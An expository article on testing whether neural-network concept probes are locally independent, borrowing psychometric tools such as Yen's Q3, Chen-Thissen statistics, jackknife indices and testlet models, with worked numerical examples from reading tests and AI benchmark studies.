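# Testing whether concept probes are locally independent

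## What local independence means, for test items and for probes

Most statistical models of tests and questionnaires assume local independence, which means that answers to different questions are unrelated among people who have the same amount of whatever the questions measure. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, have checked this assumption for decades because a test that violates it gives misleading scores. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem. They use small fitted functions called concept probes to turn a network's internal numbers into scores for concepts such as "this text is negative" or "this reply is deceptive", and the scores of different probes often rise and fall together. The concepts themselves may be related, or one probe may be responding to something that another probe should measure.

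Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry gave the standard example in 1968. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they read journal A and whether they read journal B.

| | Read both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 | 1,000 |
| High education | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| Low education | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 500 |

Over the whole sample, people who read journal A are more likely to read journal B. Of the 500 people who read A, 52% also read B, compared with 28% of the 500 who don't. If the two habits were unrelated, about 200 people would read both journals, but 260 do.

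Within each education level, reading A and reading B are independent. Among the 500 highly educated people, 400 read A and 300 read B, so if the two were independent, 400/500 × 300/500 = 240/500 would read both, which is exactly the figure in the table. Among the 500 less educated people, 100 read A and 100 read B, so the expected figure is 100/500 × 100/500 = 20/500, which also matches exactly. The whole association between the journals is explained by educated people being more likely to read each one.

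The survey recorded education. If it hadn't, a statistician could still have posited an unobserved variable with two values to account for the correlation in the same way. Such a variable is called a latent variable, and a model that sorts people into unobserved categories is called a latent class model. Andrich (1991), in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, traces the term "local independence" to Lazarsfeld and Henry. "Local" means that the correlation is zero among people with the same value of the latent variable, though correlation is expected across people with different values.

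### The definition

Write X₁, …, Xₙ for a person's responses to n items and θ for the latent variable. Local independence holds if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ | θ)

for every pattern of responses and every value of θ. Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, call this the strong form. In practice most checks use a weak form, which requires only that each pair of items has zero covariance at fixed θ. The gap between the two is real, if rarely important. Toss two fair coins and let a third item count as correct whenever the coins match. Every pair of the three is independent, yet any two of them determine the third, so the weak form holds and the strong form fails.

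Item response theory, the family of models behind most large tests, relies heavily on local independence. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the two things such a model needs, which are local independence and a curve for each item giving the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the curve is exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is the item's difficulty. With local independence, the probability of a whole answer sheet at a given ability is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. The main US national school assessment uses the same product in its scaling, and its technical documentation gives the formula (NCES, *Local Independence*).

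If the assumption fails, that product is wrong, and so are the estimates built on it. According to Noventa and colleagues, dependent items typically look better than they are. Suppose a test includes both "2 + 3 = ?" and "3 + 2 = ?". Almost everyone gets both right or both wrong. Under a model that assumes local independence, such close agreement can only mean that both items track ability very precisely, so the model overstates how much they reveal about the person.

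The definition allows θ to be a list of traits, not just a single number. Chen and colleagues describe models in which a table specifies in advance which items depend on which traits, while the traits can correlate with each other. This version is the closest to probes, since people usually build a set of probes to measure several concepts.

### Probes as items

For each input, or for each token of it, a neural network computes a long vector of numbers at each of its layers. Call the vector at one layer the activation, h. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers make a concept probe. They collect inputs, label each one for the concept, record the activations, and train a simple model to predict the labels from them. If the model is linear, its score is

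s = w·h + b,

that is, each number in the activation times a weight, all added up, plus a constant. The weight vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and a high score means that the activation lies far along it. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

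The vocabulary of testing carries over like this:

| In a test | With probes |
|---|---|
| respondent | input text or image |
| item | concept probe |
| response | probe score |
| latent variable | the state of the concept or concepts in the input |

The analogy between test items and probes is imperfect, because a student might answer the same question differently on another day, whereas a fixed network without added randomness always gives the same input the same activation, and hence the same score. All the randomness in probe scores must therefore come from sampling inputs from a population. Some psychometric models similarly treat people as a random sample. Chen and colleagues distinguish this approach from treating each person's trait level as an unknown constant, and think the sampling view may be the more solid foundation. Under this view, any finding of local independence is specific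 to the population of inputs. Probes that pass on product reviews might fail on news stories.

Probing studies seldom discuss whether their probes are locally independent. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that these studies typically train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent.

### What to hold fixed

For a school test, ability is the natural thing to hold fixed, but for probes there are at least three candidates, and a test of local independence means something different for each.

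A test for local independence is uninformative if it holds the whole activation h fixed. Each probe's score, s = w·h + b, is then a constant, and constants don't covary, so every set of probes passes, even ten copies of the same probe.

A better idea is to hold known concept labels fixed by grouping inputs that share the same labels and looking for correlation inside each group, as in the journal example. This needs no statistical model, but it does need a label for every concept and enough inputs in every group, and the number of groups grows quickly as concepts are added. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and domain (four). That makes 48 groups, with about 21 of the 1,007 test sentences in each. Labels are also coarse. "Negative" covers both a mild grumble and a furious rant. If a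 negativity probe and an anger probe both respond to that difference, their scores will stay correlated among the negative texts, even if each probe measures its own concept well.

The result also depends on which labels the researcher fixes. Suppose restaurant reviews have a binary label T for good service and another, N, for good food. The food score is N plus noise, and the service score is contaminated by food, so it equals T + 0.5N plus noise. If the researcher fixes both labels and the two noise terms are unrelated, the residual covariance is zero and doesn't reveal the contamination. If the researcher fixes only T, food quality still varies between reviews and produces a covariance of 0.5 times the variance of N, which is 0.125 when food is good in half of the reviews at each level of service. So measuring correlations among probes with every concept fixed doesn't replace checking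 each probe against the other concepts with only its own concept fixed. Psychometricians call the second check a test for item bias, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups get different scores on an item.

The remaining option is to infer a latent variable from the scores themselves. A one-factor model, for example, treats each score as a multiple of one hidden number plus its own noise, and any correlation the hidden number fails to reproduce is residual dependence. This approach needs no labels, but the model has to be restricted, because an unrestricted latent variable can explain any data. A one-factor model also needs at least four probes to be testable. Three probes have three correlations, and the model has three loadings to fit to them, which leaves nothing to test. Four probes have six correlations and only four loadings. The inferred variable may also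 be something uninteresting, such as text length, in which case the researcher has held the wrong thing fixed.

### The residual covariance of two probes

For linear probes the test comes down to one short formula. Fix the latent variable. Among the inputs that share this value, the activation has a mean m and a covariance matrix Σ, whose entries record how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. The first probe's score differs from its own mean by w₁ᵀ(h − m), since the constant b cancels, and the second probe's by w₂ᵀ(h − m). Multiply the two deviations and average over inputs:

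cov(s₁, s₂ | θ) = w₁ᵀ E[(h − m)(h − m)ᵀ] w₂ = w₁ᵀΣw₂.

The residual correlation is w₁ᵀΣw₂ divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations, √(w₁ᵀΣw₁) and √(w₂ᵀΣw₂). Two linear probes satisfy the weak form of local independence when w₁ᵀΣw₂ = 0 at every value of the latent variable.

The formula involves Σ as well as the two directions. To see why this matters, take an activation of only two numbers, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.6 between them once the latent variable is fixed:

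Σ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. Each simply reads off one of the two numbers, and their residual correlation is 0.6. Now replace (0, 1) by (−0.6, 1). Multiplying Σ by this vector gives (0, 0.64), whose product with (1, 0) is zero. The residual correlation has vanished, although the two probes now stand at an angle of about 121 degrees. **Perpendicular probes can be dependent, and probes that are far from perpendicular can be uncorrelated.**

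Training tends to produce directions like (−0.6, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction along which two classes have very different means can still separate them badly if activations also vary a lot along it within each class. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes, corrects for this within-class variation. For a concept that shifts only the second number in the toy activation, the discriminant direction is (−0.6, 1). The negative weight subtracts noise that the two numbers share. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, where one channel carries signal plus noise and the other carries only the same noise. The weights (1, −1) then recover the signal perfectly, even though the second channel contains no signal.

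Good training does not guarantee local independence. Suppose a second concept shifts only the first number, and its probe is also fitted by Fisher's method. The probe's direction is (1, −0.6), and the residual correlation between the two optimal probes is −0.6, because each subtracts a share of the number that the other relies on.

This is a problem for the common practice of treating the angle between probes as a test of independence. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures entanglement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and takes values near 0 to suggest independence. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the weight vectors of six probes in each of five models, finds no cosine larger than 0.25 in size and an average below 0.06, and concludes that the six dimensions are structurally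 independent. This result rules out six near-copies of one weight vector, but the scores could still be correlated, because the calculation doesn't use Σ. Small cosines are also expected by default in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

There is good evidence that Σ makes a practical difference. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true from false statements in one domain and tested them in others. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors predicted how well a probe worked in another domain, with an R² of 0.56. When they included the covariance of the test data, using a normalised w₁ᵀΣw₂, R² rose to 0.98. Their explanation is that the data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so an ordinary cosine mostly reflects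 dimensions in which the data barely vary.

However, Ying and colleagues' Σ is the covariance over the whole test set, true and false statements together, not a residual correlation. A total covariance is the sum of the average covariance at fixed θ and the covariance of the means as θ varies. In the journal example, the total is 260/1,000 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, and all of it comes from the means. Two probes that both separate true from false will correlate over a mixed test set for that reason alone, so only the covariance at fixed θ bears on local independence.

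### Where residual dependence comes from

Suppose two probes do show a residual correlation. There are several possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The simplest cause of local dependence is an omitted latent variable, which varies among the inputs and affects both scores, but which nobody has held fixed. Noventa and colleagues count any unaccounted-for trait, major or minor, as a violation of local independence. For probes, the omitted variable could be how formal a text is or how strongly the writer feels.

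The network may also represent two concepts along overlapping directions, so that an input with more of one concept also moves partly along the other's direction. A readout that responds to a second concept for this reason is *entangled*. A readout is *confounded* if it responds to a second attribute because the two went together in its training data. For example, if most of the training reviews that praise the service also praise the food, then weight on the food direction helps to predict the service labels. Both kinds of probe give a service score that changes with the review's opinion of the food. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists the general problem, that a concept's score absorbs contributions from correlated concepts, among those that probes share with related methods.

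Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, separates the two mechanisms in a simulation. Each artificial activation is Tu + Nv plus noise in 256 dimensions. T is the target concept, N is a nuisance (a different attribute that may still move the target's score), and u and v are their directions. Klein measures how far the target score shifts when only N flips, as a share of the gap between the two target classes.

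When u and v are perpendicular, the shift is about zero if T and N agree in half of the training examples and about 0.75 if they agree in 90% of them, so confounding alone causes this shift. Klein then keeps the agreement at half and lets the two directions overlap. Across the range of overlaps, the shift grows by 0.83 to 0.87 for standard probes, while their AUROC changes by at most 0.03. This increase comes from entanglement alone, and it would be hard to detect by checking accuracy. Klein cautions that the simulation isn't a model of real networks, but it shows that either mechanism is enough to produce a shift by itself. Balanced training data fix the confounded probe but barely change the entangled one.

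Dependence can also come from a shared prompt or method. For ordinary tests, the psychometrician Wendy Yen's 1993 list of causes includes fatigue, practice, item format, a shared reading passage and the raters. One possible equivalent for probes is the wrapper text around a task. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied this text while building directions that separate an evaluation framing from a deployment framing. Two directions from the same wrappers but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37. Noël studied only one contrast, so extending the result to several concepts is an inference, but probes for different concepts may well share a component if they are built with the same wrapper.

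A result in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* hints at this. Before any probes were trained, a single component accounted for 68–97% of the variance in the paper's mean activation differences, and the paper interprets that component as a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt.

Quirks of the network can also make probe scores correlate. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that the language model Gemma 3 concentrates a large share of its activation variance in one coordinate. If that coordinate still varies when the latent variable is held fixed, one entry of Σ is much larger than the rest, and any two probes that both put some weight on that coordinate will have correlated scores, whatever their concepts.

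Finally, one concept may affect another. Noventa and colleagues give the example of a prerequisite, where a person who can work out 1/2 + 1/3 can also work out 2 + 3, but the reverse need not hold. Similarly, a text that mentions a dog necessarily mentions an animal. The network may also compute one concept partly from another, for example by detecting sarcasm first and using it to determine whether a review is negative. A purely logical link between concepts disappears when the researcher holds both labels fixed. If the researcher conditions on an inferred latent variable instead, the link can remain as residual dependence, even though neither probe is faulty.

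The size of a residual correlation doesn't show which of these is responsible. Noventa and colleagues cite results showing that data alone can't distinguish a model with several traits from a model with one trait and dependent items, and that quite different mechanisms can generate the same amount of dependence. Probe researchers have more ways to find out than researchers who test people. They can retrain a probe on balanced data, rewrite the input so that only one concept changes, or push the activation along a chosen direction and observe the downstream effects, which is known as steering.

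### Whether anyone has run the test on probes

As of December 2026, no study appears to have run the psychometric tests on a set of activation probes. Four arXiv searches that month found none. They covered local independence and its standard statistic, item bias, designs that cross several traits with several methods of measuring them, and factor models of probe scores.

The standard statistic for checking local independence between test items is Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals after fitting a measurement model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) computes it for benchmark questions, with language models as the students. Average values are near zero, and on the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag only about 1% of question pairs exceed 0.20, a common threshold. The questions in those pairs probably share a template or a topic. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*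 (2026) applies Q3 to verdicts on the separate criteria of a grading rubric. Because Q3 is biased in samples of 48, the paper also simulates data that satisfy local independence exactly, and flags a pair of criteria only if its Q3 is larger in magnitude than 95% of the simulated values. Tests of probes on small groups of inputs would need a similar safeguard. Both papers analyze judgements of what a model writes, and neither examines activations.

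Among work on probes, Klein comes closest to testing local independence. It measures how much a probe's score depends on a named nuisance when the target is held fixed, which checks a single probe against another concept. The probing work lacks a check on pairs of probes, with a residual correlation for each pair and a threshold for calling it too large.

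## Reading tests: questions that share a passage

Educational testers have had such a check since 1984, when Wendy Yen proposed Q3, and reading tests show why they need it. A typical reading test asks several questions about each passage. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* points out that this saves time, because test takers don't have to read a long text to answer a single question. Psychometricians call a group of questions about the same material a testlet.

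Two pupils who read equally well can still differ in how hard they find a passage. One may already know the subject, or the other may misread a sentence that three of the questions depend on. Either would affect several answers at once, so the answers stay correlated after the analyst accounts for reading ability.

Suppose that 1,000 pupils have exactly the same reading ability and that they all read a passage about glaciers. Half of them already know something about glaciers and get each question right 80% of the time. The others get each question right 40% of the time. Within each half, the answers to any two questions are independent. On average, 320 pupils from the knowledgeable half and 80 from the other half get both right:

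| | Second question right | Second question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First question right | 400 | 200 |
| First question wrong | 200 | 200 |

Of the 1,000 pupils, 600 answer each question correctly, so if the answers were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 360 pupils to get both right. The correlation between the two answers is 0.17. Reading ability doesn't vary among these pupils, so it can't explain any of the correlation.

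### Calculating Q3

In a real test ability does vary, and nobody knows its value for any pupil, so the analyst has to fit a model first. The Rasch model's item response curve has the same steepness for every question, while the two-parameter curve,

P(θ) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))),

has a separate steepness, a, for each one. Psychometricians call a the question's discrimination, because a steep curve separates stronger pupils from weaker ones sharply. Yen proposed Q3 for a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing, but analysts use it with all three.

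The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model to everyone's answers, which gives a curve for each question.
2. Estimate each pupil's ability, θ̂, from that pupil's answers.
3. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and subtract the predicted chance of a right answer. The difference, d = X − P(θ̂), is the residual.
4. For each pair of questions, correlate the two sets of residuals across pupils. That correlation is Q3.

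For a pupil with an estimated ability of 1 and a question with a = 1 and b = 0, the curve gives a 73% chance of a right answer. The residual is 0.27 if the pupil gets the question right and −0.73 if not. When pupils who do better than predicted on one glacier question also tend to do better than predicted on another, Q3 for that pair of questions goes up.

Q3 also depends on the curves being right. If two questions both have curves of the wrong shape, the model's predictions for both will be wrong in similar ways for the same pupils, and the residuals will correlate even if the questions don't share a passage. Some other tests of local independence avoid this problem by not assuming a curve.

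### Why the expected value is negative

Q3 does not average zero even when local independence holds, because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers that produce the residuals. In the Rasch model, the standard estimate is the ability at which the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number. Each pupil's residuals therefore add up to zero, so a pupil who does better than predicted on some questions must do worse on others.

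Suppose each of the n residuals has variance v and each pair of them has covariance c. Since their sum is always zero, its variance is zero too:

nv + n(n − 1)c = 0, so c/v = −1/(n − 1).

For 21 questions, the expected Q3 is −0.05. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the age-friendly cities and communities questionnaire for Sweden* (2026) tested a 23-item questionnaire about how well cities suit older people. The formula gives −0.045 for 23 items, and the average over all 253 pairs was −0.044. The formula was further off for a nine-item scale that Christensen, Makransky and Horton simulated with no dependence in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (2017). It gives −0.125, but the median Q3 for each pair was between −0.06 and −0.10.

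This bias would matter a lot for probes, because people often study them in small sets. If an analyst fits a one-factor model to six probes with similar loadings and estimates the factor from those six scores, the expected residual correlation is about −0.2. A pair with a residual correlation of zero would then be more closely related than the model predicts.

### Omitted variables and copied answers

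In 1997 the psychometricians Wen-Hung Chen and David Thissen distinguished two kinds of local dependence. In *underlying* dependence, an omitted latent variable affects both answers, as knowledge of glaciers does in the example. In *surface* dependence, the answer to one question repeats the answer to another. This might happen because the questions are nearly identical, or because a pupil who runs out of time leaves both blank.

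Both explanations can produce the same table. Suppose that nobody knows anything about glaciers and every pupil has a 60% chance of getting each question right, but for one pupil in six, the result on the second question is always the same as the result on the first. Then 1,000 × (1/6 × 0.6 + 5/6 × 0.36) = 400 pupils get both right, and the other three cells also match the table above. No statistic computed from this pair of questions alone can tell the two explanations apart.

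The other questions on the passage can help distinguish shared knowledge from copying. Knowledge of glaciers should raise the correlation between every pair of those questions, while copying between two questions needn't affect a third. Similarly, a shared prompt wrapper should affect every probe built with it. Two probes trained on nearly the same labels would be unusually correlated with each other.

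Chen and Thissen also proposed two statistics, X² and G², that compare a table like the one above with the table that the fitted model predicts. With O for an observed count and E for the expected count in the same cell, they are

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E and G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E),

summed over the four cells. In the glacier example the expected counts are 360, 240, 240 and 160, which gives X² = 27.8 and G² = 27.7. In a real test, the analyst works out the expected table at each level of ability and averages over the distribution of ability, so this method needs no ability estimate for individual pupils. The same comparison also works when the latent variable is a category, such as having a disease.

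According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of the 1997 paper, X² and G² are no more powerful than Q3, but when local independence holds they closely follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so only 5% of independent pairs should exceed 3.84. However, in a later simulation study, *Local Dependence Diagnostics in IRT Modeling of Binary Data*, Liu and Maydeu-Olivares (2013) concluded that the pairwise X² had an unacceptable rate of false alarms.

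### How large a residual correlation is too large

The most common rule for Q3 is to flag any pair above 0.2. Christensen and colleagues found published studies with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, often with no reference for the choice. They reanalyzed teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren for hyperactivity and impulsivity. The highest Q3 was 0.34, for the items "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn", and the next was 0.26, for "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively". A cut-off of 0.7 would flag neither pair, 0.3 would flag only the first, and 0.1 would flag both and three more.

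To find out what chance alone would produce, they used the fitted model to generate 10,000 artificial data sets, all satisfying local independence, and ran the whole Q3 calculation on each one. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. The largest Q3 among the 36 pairs was below 0.19 in 95% of the artificial data sets and below 0.24 in 99%, so the two highest Q3 values in the real data were higher than chance would be likely to produce.

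The threshold is much lower for an analyst who names one pair in advance, because the largest of 36 correlations will tend to be high even if every pair is independent. The 95th percentile for a single pair was about 0.06. With probes, somebody who predicted that an anger probe and a negativity probe would overlap could likewise use a single-pair threshold, but not if they had chosen that pair by searching all pairs for the highest correlation.

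Christensen and colleagues repeated the simulation for 204 combinations of test length, sample size, number of answer categories and average ability. The threshold for the largest Q3 rose with the number of items and fell with the number of people, so no single value suits every test. The threshold varied less for the difference between the largest Q3 and the average Q3, which also corrects for most of the negative bias. As a rough guide, they treat a pair as dependent if its Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average. This may be too strict for short scales, since their 5% threshold for the nine hyperactivity items was 0.26 above the average.

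The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version of the Hooked on Nicotine Checklist* (2026) used the fixed cut-off of 0.20 and concluded that local independence held because the highest Q3 was 0.196. The checklist has ten items, so the expected average Q3 is about −0.11. If the actual average was close to that, the highest Q3 was about 0.31 above it and would clearly fail the relative rule.

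Reading tests don't always fail checks for local independence. In *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency*, no pair of questions had an adjusted Q3 above 0.20 in the sample of students or in either of the two samples of adults.

Simulation is especially useful for small samples. *Explorations into Local Independence with T-Rasch* (1999) uses data from only 30 people and ten items, and compares each pair of items with 1,000 simulated data sets. For three pairs, no simulated data set showed as much dependence as the real one. The test should be two-sided, because a strong negative correlation is also a form of dependence and a one-sided test will miss it. In the same example, one pair had a negative residual correlation, and the program rated it as more consistent with local independence than 996 of the 1,000 simulations.

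These simulations contain no dependent items, so they can measure a rule's false alarms but not how often it would detect real dependence. Christensen and colleagues cite a permutation test for Q3 by Finch and Jeffers that kept false alarms under control and detected more dependence than the 0.2 cut-off did.

Probe studies may have the opposite problem from small tests. With 10,000 independent inputs, a correlation varies by only about 0.01 by chance, so a simulated threshold would flag many pairs whose dependence is real but too small to matter. Researchers would need to decide how large a residual correlation must be to matter in practice, as well as check whether it could be due to chance.

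### Removing a question

One way to judge whether dependence between two questions matters in practice is to remove one of them and refit the model. A one-factor model tends to overestimate the discrimination of dependent questions, such as "2 + 3 = ?" and "3 + 2 = ?". *Detecting Overestimation of Discrimination Parameter Applying Mutual Information* (Sano, 2009) describes this as the typical effect of surface dependence. Removing one of the two questions should therefore lower the estimated discrimination of the other.

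*A Diagnostic Procedure to Detect Departures from Local Independence in Item Response Theory Models* (Edwards, Houts and Cai, 2017) turned this idea into a systematic test. The analyst leaves out each item in turn, refits the model, and calculates how much every other item's discrimination changes, relative to its standard error. This value is called the jackknife slope index. A large positive value for a pair means that including one item inflated the other's discrimination.

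The changes can be small even when two items are clearly related. *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample of Young Adult Men* applied the same idea to "salience" (how much gaming occupies someone's thoughts) and "tolerance" (the need to play for longer). Removing the tolerance item lowered the discrimination of salience from 1.92 to 1.63, and removing the salience item lowered that of tolerance from 2.03 to 1.75. The study treated these drops of about 15% as small enough to keep a one-factor model.

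Removing dependent items sometimes changes almost nothing. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* put ten questionnaires on one scale and found that 10% of the item pairs had a Q3 beyond ±0.25. Some of the most frequently flagged items were about climbing stairs and walking more than a mile. After the researchers removed the worst items, the parameters of the remaining ones correlated above 0.99 with their original values, and the predicted answers did not change noticeably. This is good evidence that dependence hadn't distorted the other items' curves, but it doesn't show that the full set of items measured people as precisely as the model implied.

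The index also needs a threshold, and a poorly chosen one can miss a pair it should flag. *Psychometric properties of the generalized anxiety disorder-7 (GAD-7) in a sample of workers* reports a highest value of 4.83, just under a cut-off of 4.98, and concludes that there is no problem. That cut-off matches the average of the 21 published values plus 2.58 standard deviations. The highest value is one of the 21, so it raised the cut-off it was compared with. The cut-off would be about 4.0 if it were calculated from the other 20 values, and the pair would exceed it.

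### What shared passages do to reliability

The main practical cost of ignoring passages is a false impression of precision. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its total scores that reflects true differences between people and not measurement error. A standard way to estimate it is coefficient alpha. If a test has k parts,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total score).

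Suppose a test has four passages with ten questions on each. Every question has a variance of 1, and two questions correlate at 0.16 if they share a passage and at 0.10 if they don't. The variance of the total score is 217.6. If the analyst treats the 40 questions as the parts, alpha is 40/39 × (1 − 40/217.6) = 0.84. If the analyst treats the four passage scores as the parts, each has a variance of 24.4 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 97.6/217.6) = 0.74.

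The lower figure is the right one for predicting how pupils would do on a test with different passages, because luck with a particular passage won't carry over to the next test. By this measure, this test would need seven or eight passages to reach a reliability of 0.84. A gap of 0.06 between the two correlations was enough to produce the difference between the two reliability figures.

Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) made this comparison in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests* for two real reading tests with four passages each, and called the traditional figures "substantial overestimates". The issue became more pressing in 1994, when the SAT, a US college admissions test, put much more weight on passage-based questions. Wainer and Thissen (1996) discussed the likely consequences of a drop in the SAT's reliability in *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*

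The same mistake is possible with probes. Ten deception probes built from the same prompt wrapper share any error that comes from the wrapper, so averaging their scores doesn't cancel it. Someone who averages them may still believe that the errors of all ten are cancelling out.

Calculating reliability from passage scores is also the simplest remedy for the dependence. The analyst adds up the answers on each passage and treats the total as a single item with several possible scores. Dependence within a passage then does no harm, because the answers are no longer separate items that have to be independent. The Swedish study scored each of its questionnaire's nine topics as one item because nearly all the dependence it found was within topics. Of the 253 pairs of questions, 22 exceeded the threshold of 0.2 above the average, with residual correlations of up to 0.84, and 21 of those 22 pairs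 were on the same topic.

Combining items can also work better than deleting them. In the hyperactivity data, Christensen and colleagues compared merging the two dependent pairs with four ways of deleting one item from each. The merged version gave more information about the children than any of the shortened ones, and after merging, a test of overall fit no longer rejected the model (p = 0.081, up from 0.036). However, once a passage's questions are merged, their total doesn't show which ones the pupil got right.

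The alternative keeps the separate questions and adds a latent variable for each passage. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* describes several such models. In the two-parameter version, the curve becomes

P = exp(a(θ + γ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ + γ − b))),

where γ is a pupil's personal advantage or disadvantage on that passage. It averages zero over pupils and is unrelated to θ. The variance of γ measures how strong the passage effect is, and if that variance is zero the model reduces to the ordinary one. For probes, γ could stand for a wrapper or a training data set that several probes share. The model would then separate what those probes have in common from what all the probes measure, though it would need several probes from each of several wrappers to do so.

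### Rubric criteria and benchmark questions

Two studies from 2026 applied these methods to AI data, though not to activations. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* studies grading rubrics. A model writes 48 answers to each prompt, and a second model judges whether each answer meets each criterion. The answers correspond to pupils, the criteria to test items, and the latent variable to the overall quality of an answer.

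The study changes the Q3 calculation by estimating an answer's quality from all the criteria except the two being tested. This removes the source of the negative bias but introduces a positive one. If the estimate for an answer is too low, the answer will tend to do better than predicted on both tested criteria, so the two residuals will rise together. The study's threshold, the 95th percentile of the simulated absolute values, allows for this because the ten artificial data sets for each prompt go through the same steps.

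The table gives the results for four collections of prompts. A flagged pair is "redundant" if its Q3 is positive and "deficient" if its Q3 is negative. The last two columns show the share of redundant pairs among criteria with the least and the most similar wording, with the rate in the simulated data in brackets.

| Prompts | Mean Q3 | Mean simulated Q3 | Redundant | Deficient | Redundant, least similar | Redundant, most similar |
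|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.017 | 0.018 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.9% (4.2%) | 23.5% (11.6%) |
| Science | 0.034 | 0.038 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 4.2% (3.6%) | 20.2% (12.2%) |
| RaR Science | 0.068 | 0.108 | 5.6% | 11.2% | 3.1% (2.7%) | 13.7% (10.3%) |
| RubricBench | 0.062 | 0.078 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 3.4% (4.1%) | 16.4% (10.7%) |

The averages are positive, but all are slightly below what local independence produces in the simulations. Without that comparison, they would look like a small general dependence between criteria. In the study, overall quality accounts for an estimated 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, measured by how much information one verdict gives about the other.

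Some dependence remains. The redundant and deficient columns add up to between 12% and 17% of pairs, whereas only 5% would be flagged if local independence held. Redundant pairs are concentrated among criteria with similar wording, which suggests that rubrics sometimes include nearly the same criterion twice. Deficient pairs are at least as common as redundant ones in all four collections. They might arise when a rubric has criteria for both brevity and detail, because an answer that meets one is less likely to meet the other than its quality would suggest.

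Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, treated whole language models as the respondents. They analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted six latent structures, including a single general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a "bifactor" structure with both. The bifactor structure is the passage model with benchmarks in place of passages.

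Hardy and colleagues used modification indices to look for leftover dependence between questions. Each fitted structure assumes that the residuals of two questions are uncorrelated. The modification index for a pair estimates how much the fit would improve if the model dropped that assumption for that pair alone, and a companion statistic estimates how large the residual correlation would be. They repeated the calculation over many random samples of questions to separate consistent patterns from those specific to particular questions.

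Some pairs of questions remained linked under every structure they tried, including the best-fitting ones. Benchmark membership explained only part of the pattern. When they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, the more flexible structures could still fit well. The Swedish questionnaire was much easier to correct, since nearly all of its dependence was between items on the same known topic and the researchers knew which items to combine.

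Making the model more flexible didn't solve the problem either. When Hardy and colleagues let the benchmark factors in the bifactor structure correlate, a standard measure of misfit fell from 0.05 to 0.04, but the AUROC for predicting held-out answers dropped from 0.95 to 0.77. The more flexible model had apparently fit chance patterns in the sample.

The 4,000 models on the leaderboard are also far from independent test takers, because many are modified or merged versions of a few base models. If one base model happens to get two unrelated questions right, hundreds of models derived from it may do the same, and the two questions will look dependent. Hardy and colleagues account for shared origins in their later analyses, but not in the one that produced the modification indices. A probe study would have the same problem if its inputs were variations on a few templates.

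## A biology examination: testing without assuming a response curve

Q3 is only as reliable as the fitted curves, so a test of local independence that assumes less about them would help. But the test must assume something about the latent variable, because any set of right-or-wrong answers is locally independent given some latent variable.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved this by giving every response pattern its own class. In the survey about journals A and B, the four classes are people who read both journals, only A, only B, or neither. Everyone in a class gives the same answers, so the answers can't covary within a class and local independence holds exactly. The construction works for any number of items, though ten items can require 1,024 classes. With enough classes, it would also work for latent classes fitted to the concepts in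 a set of images.

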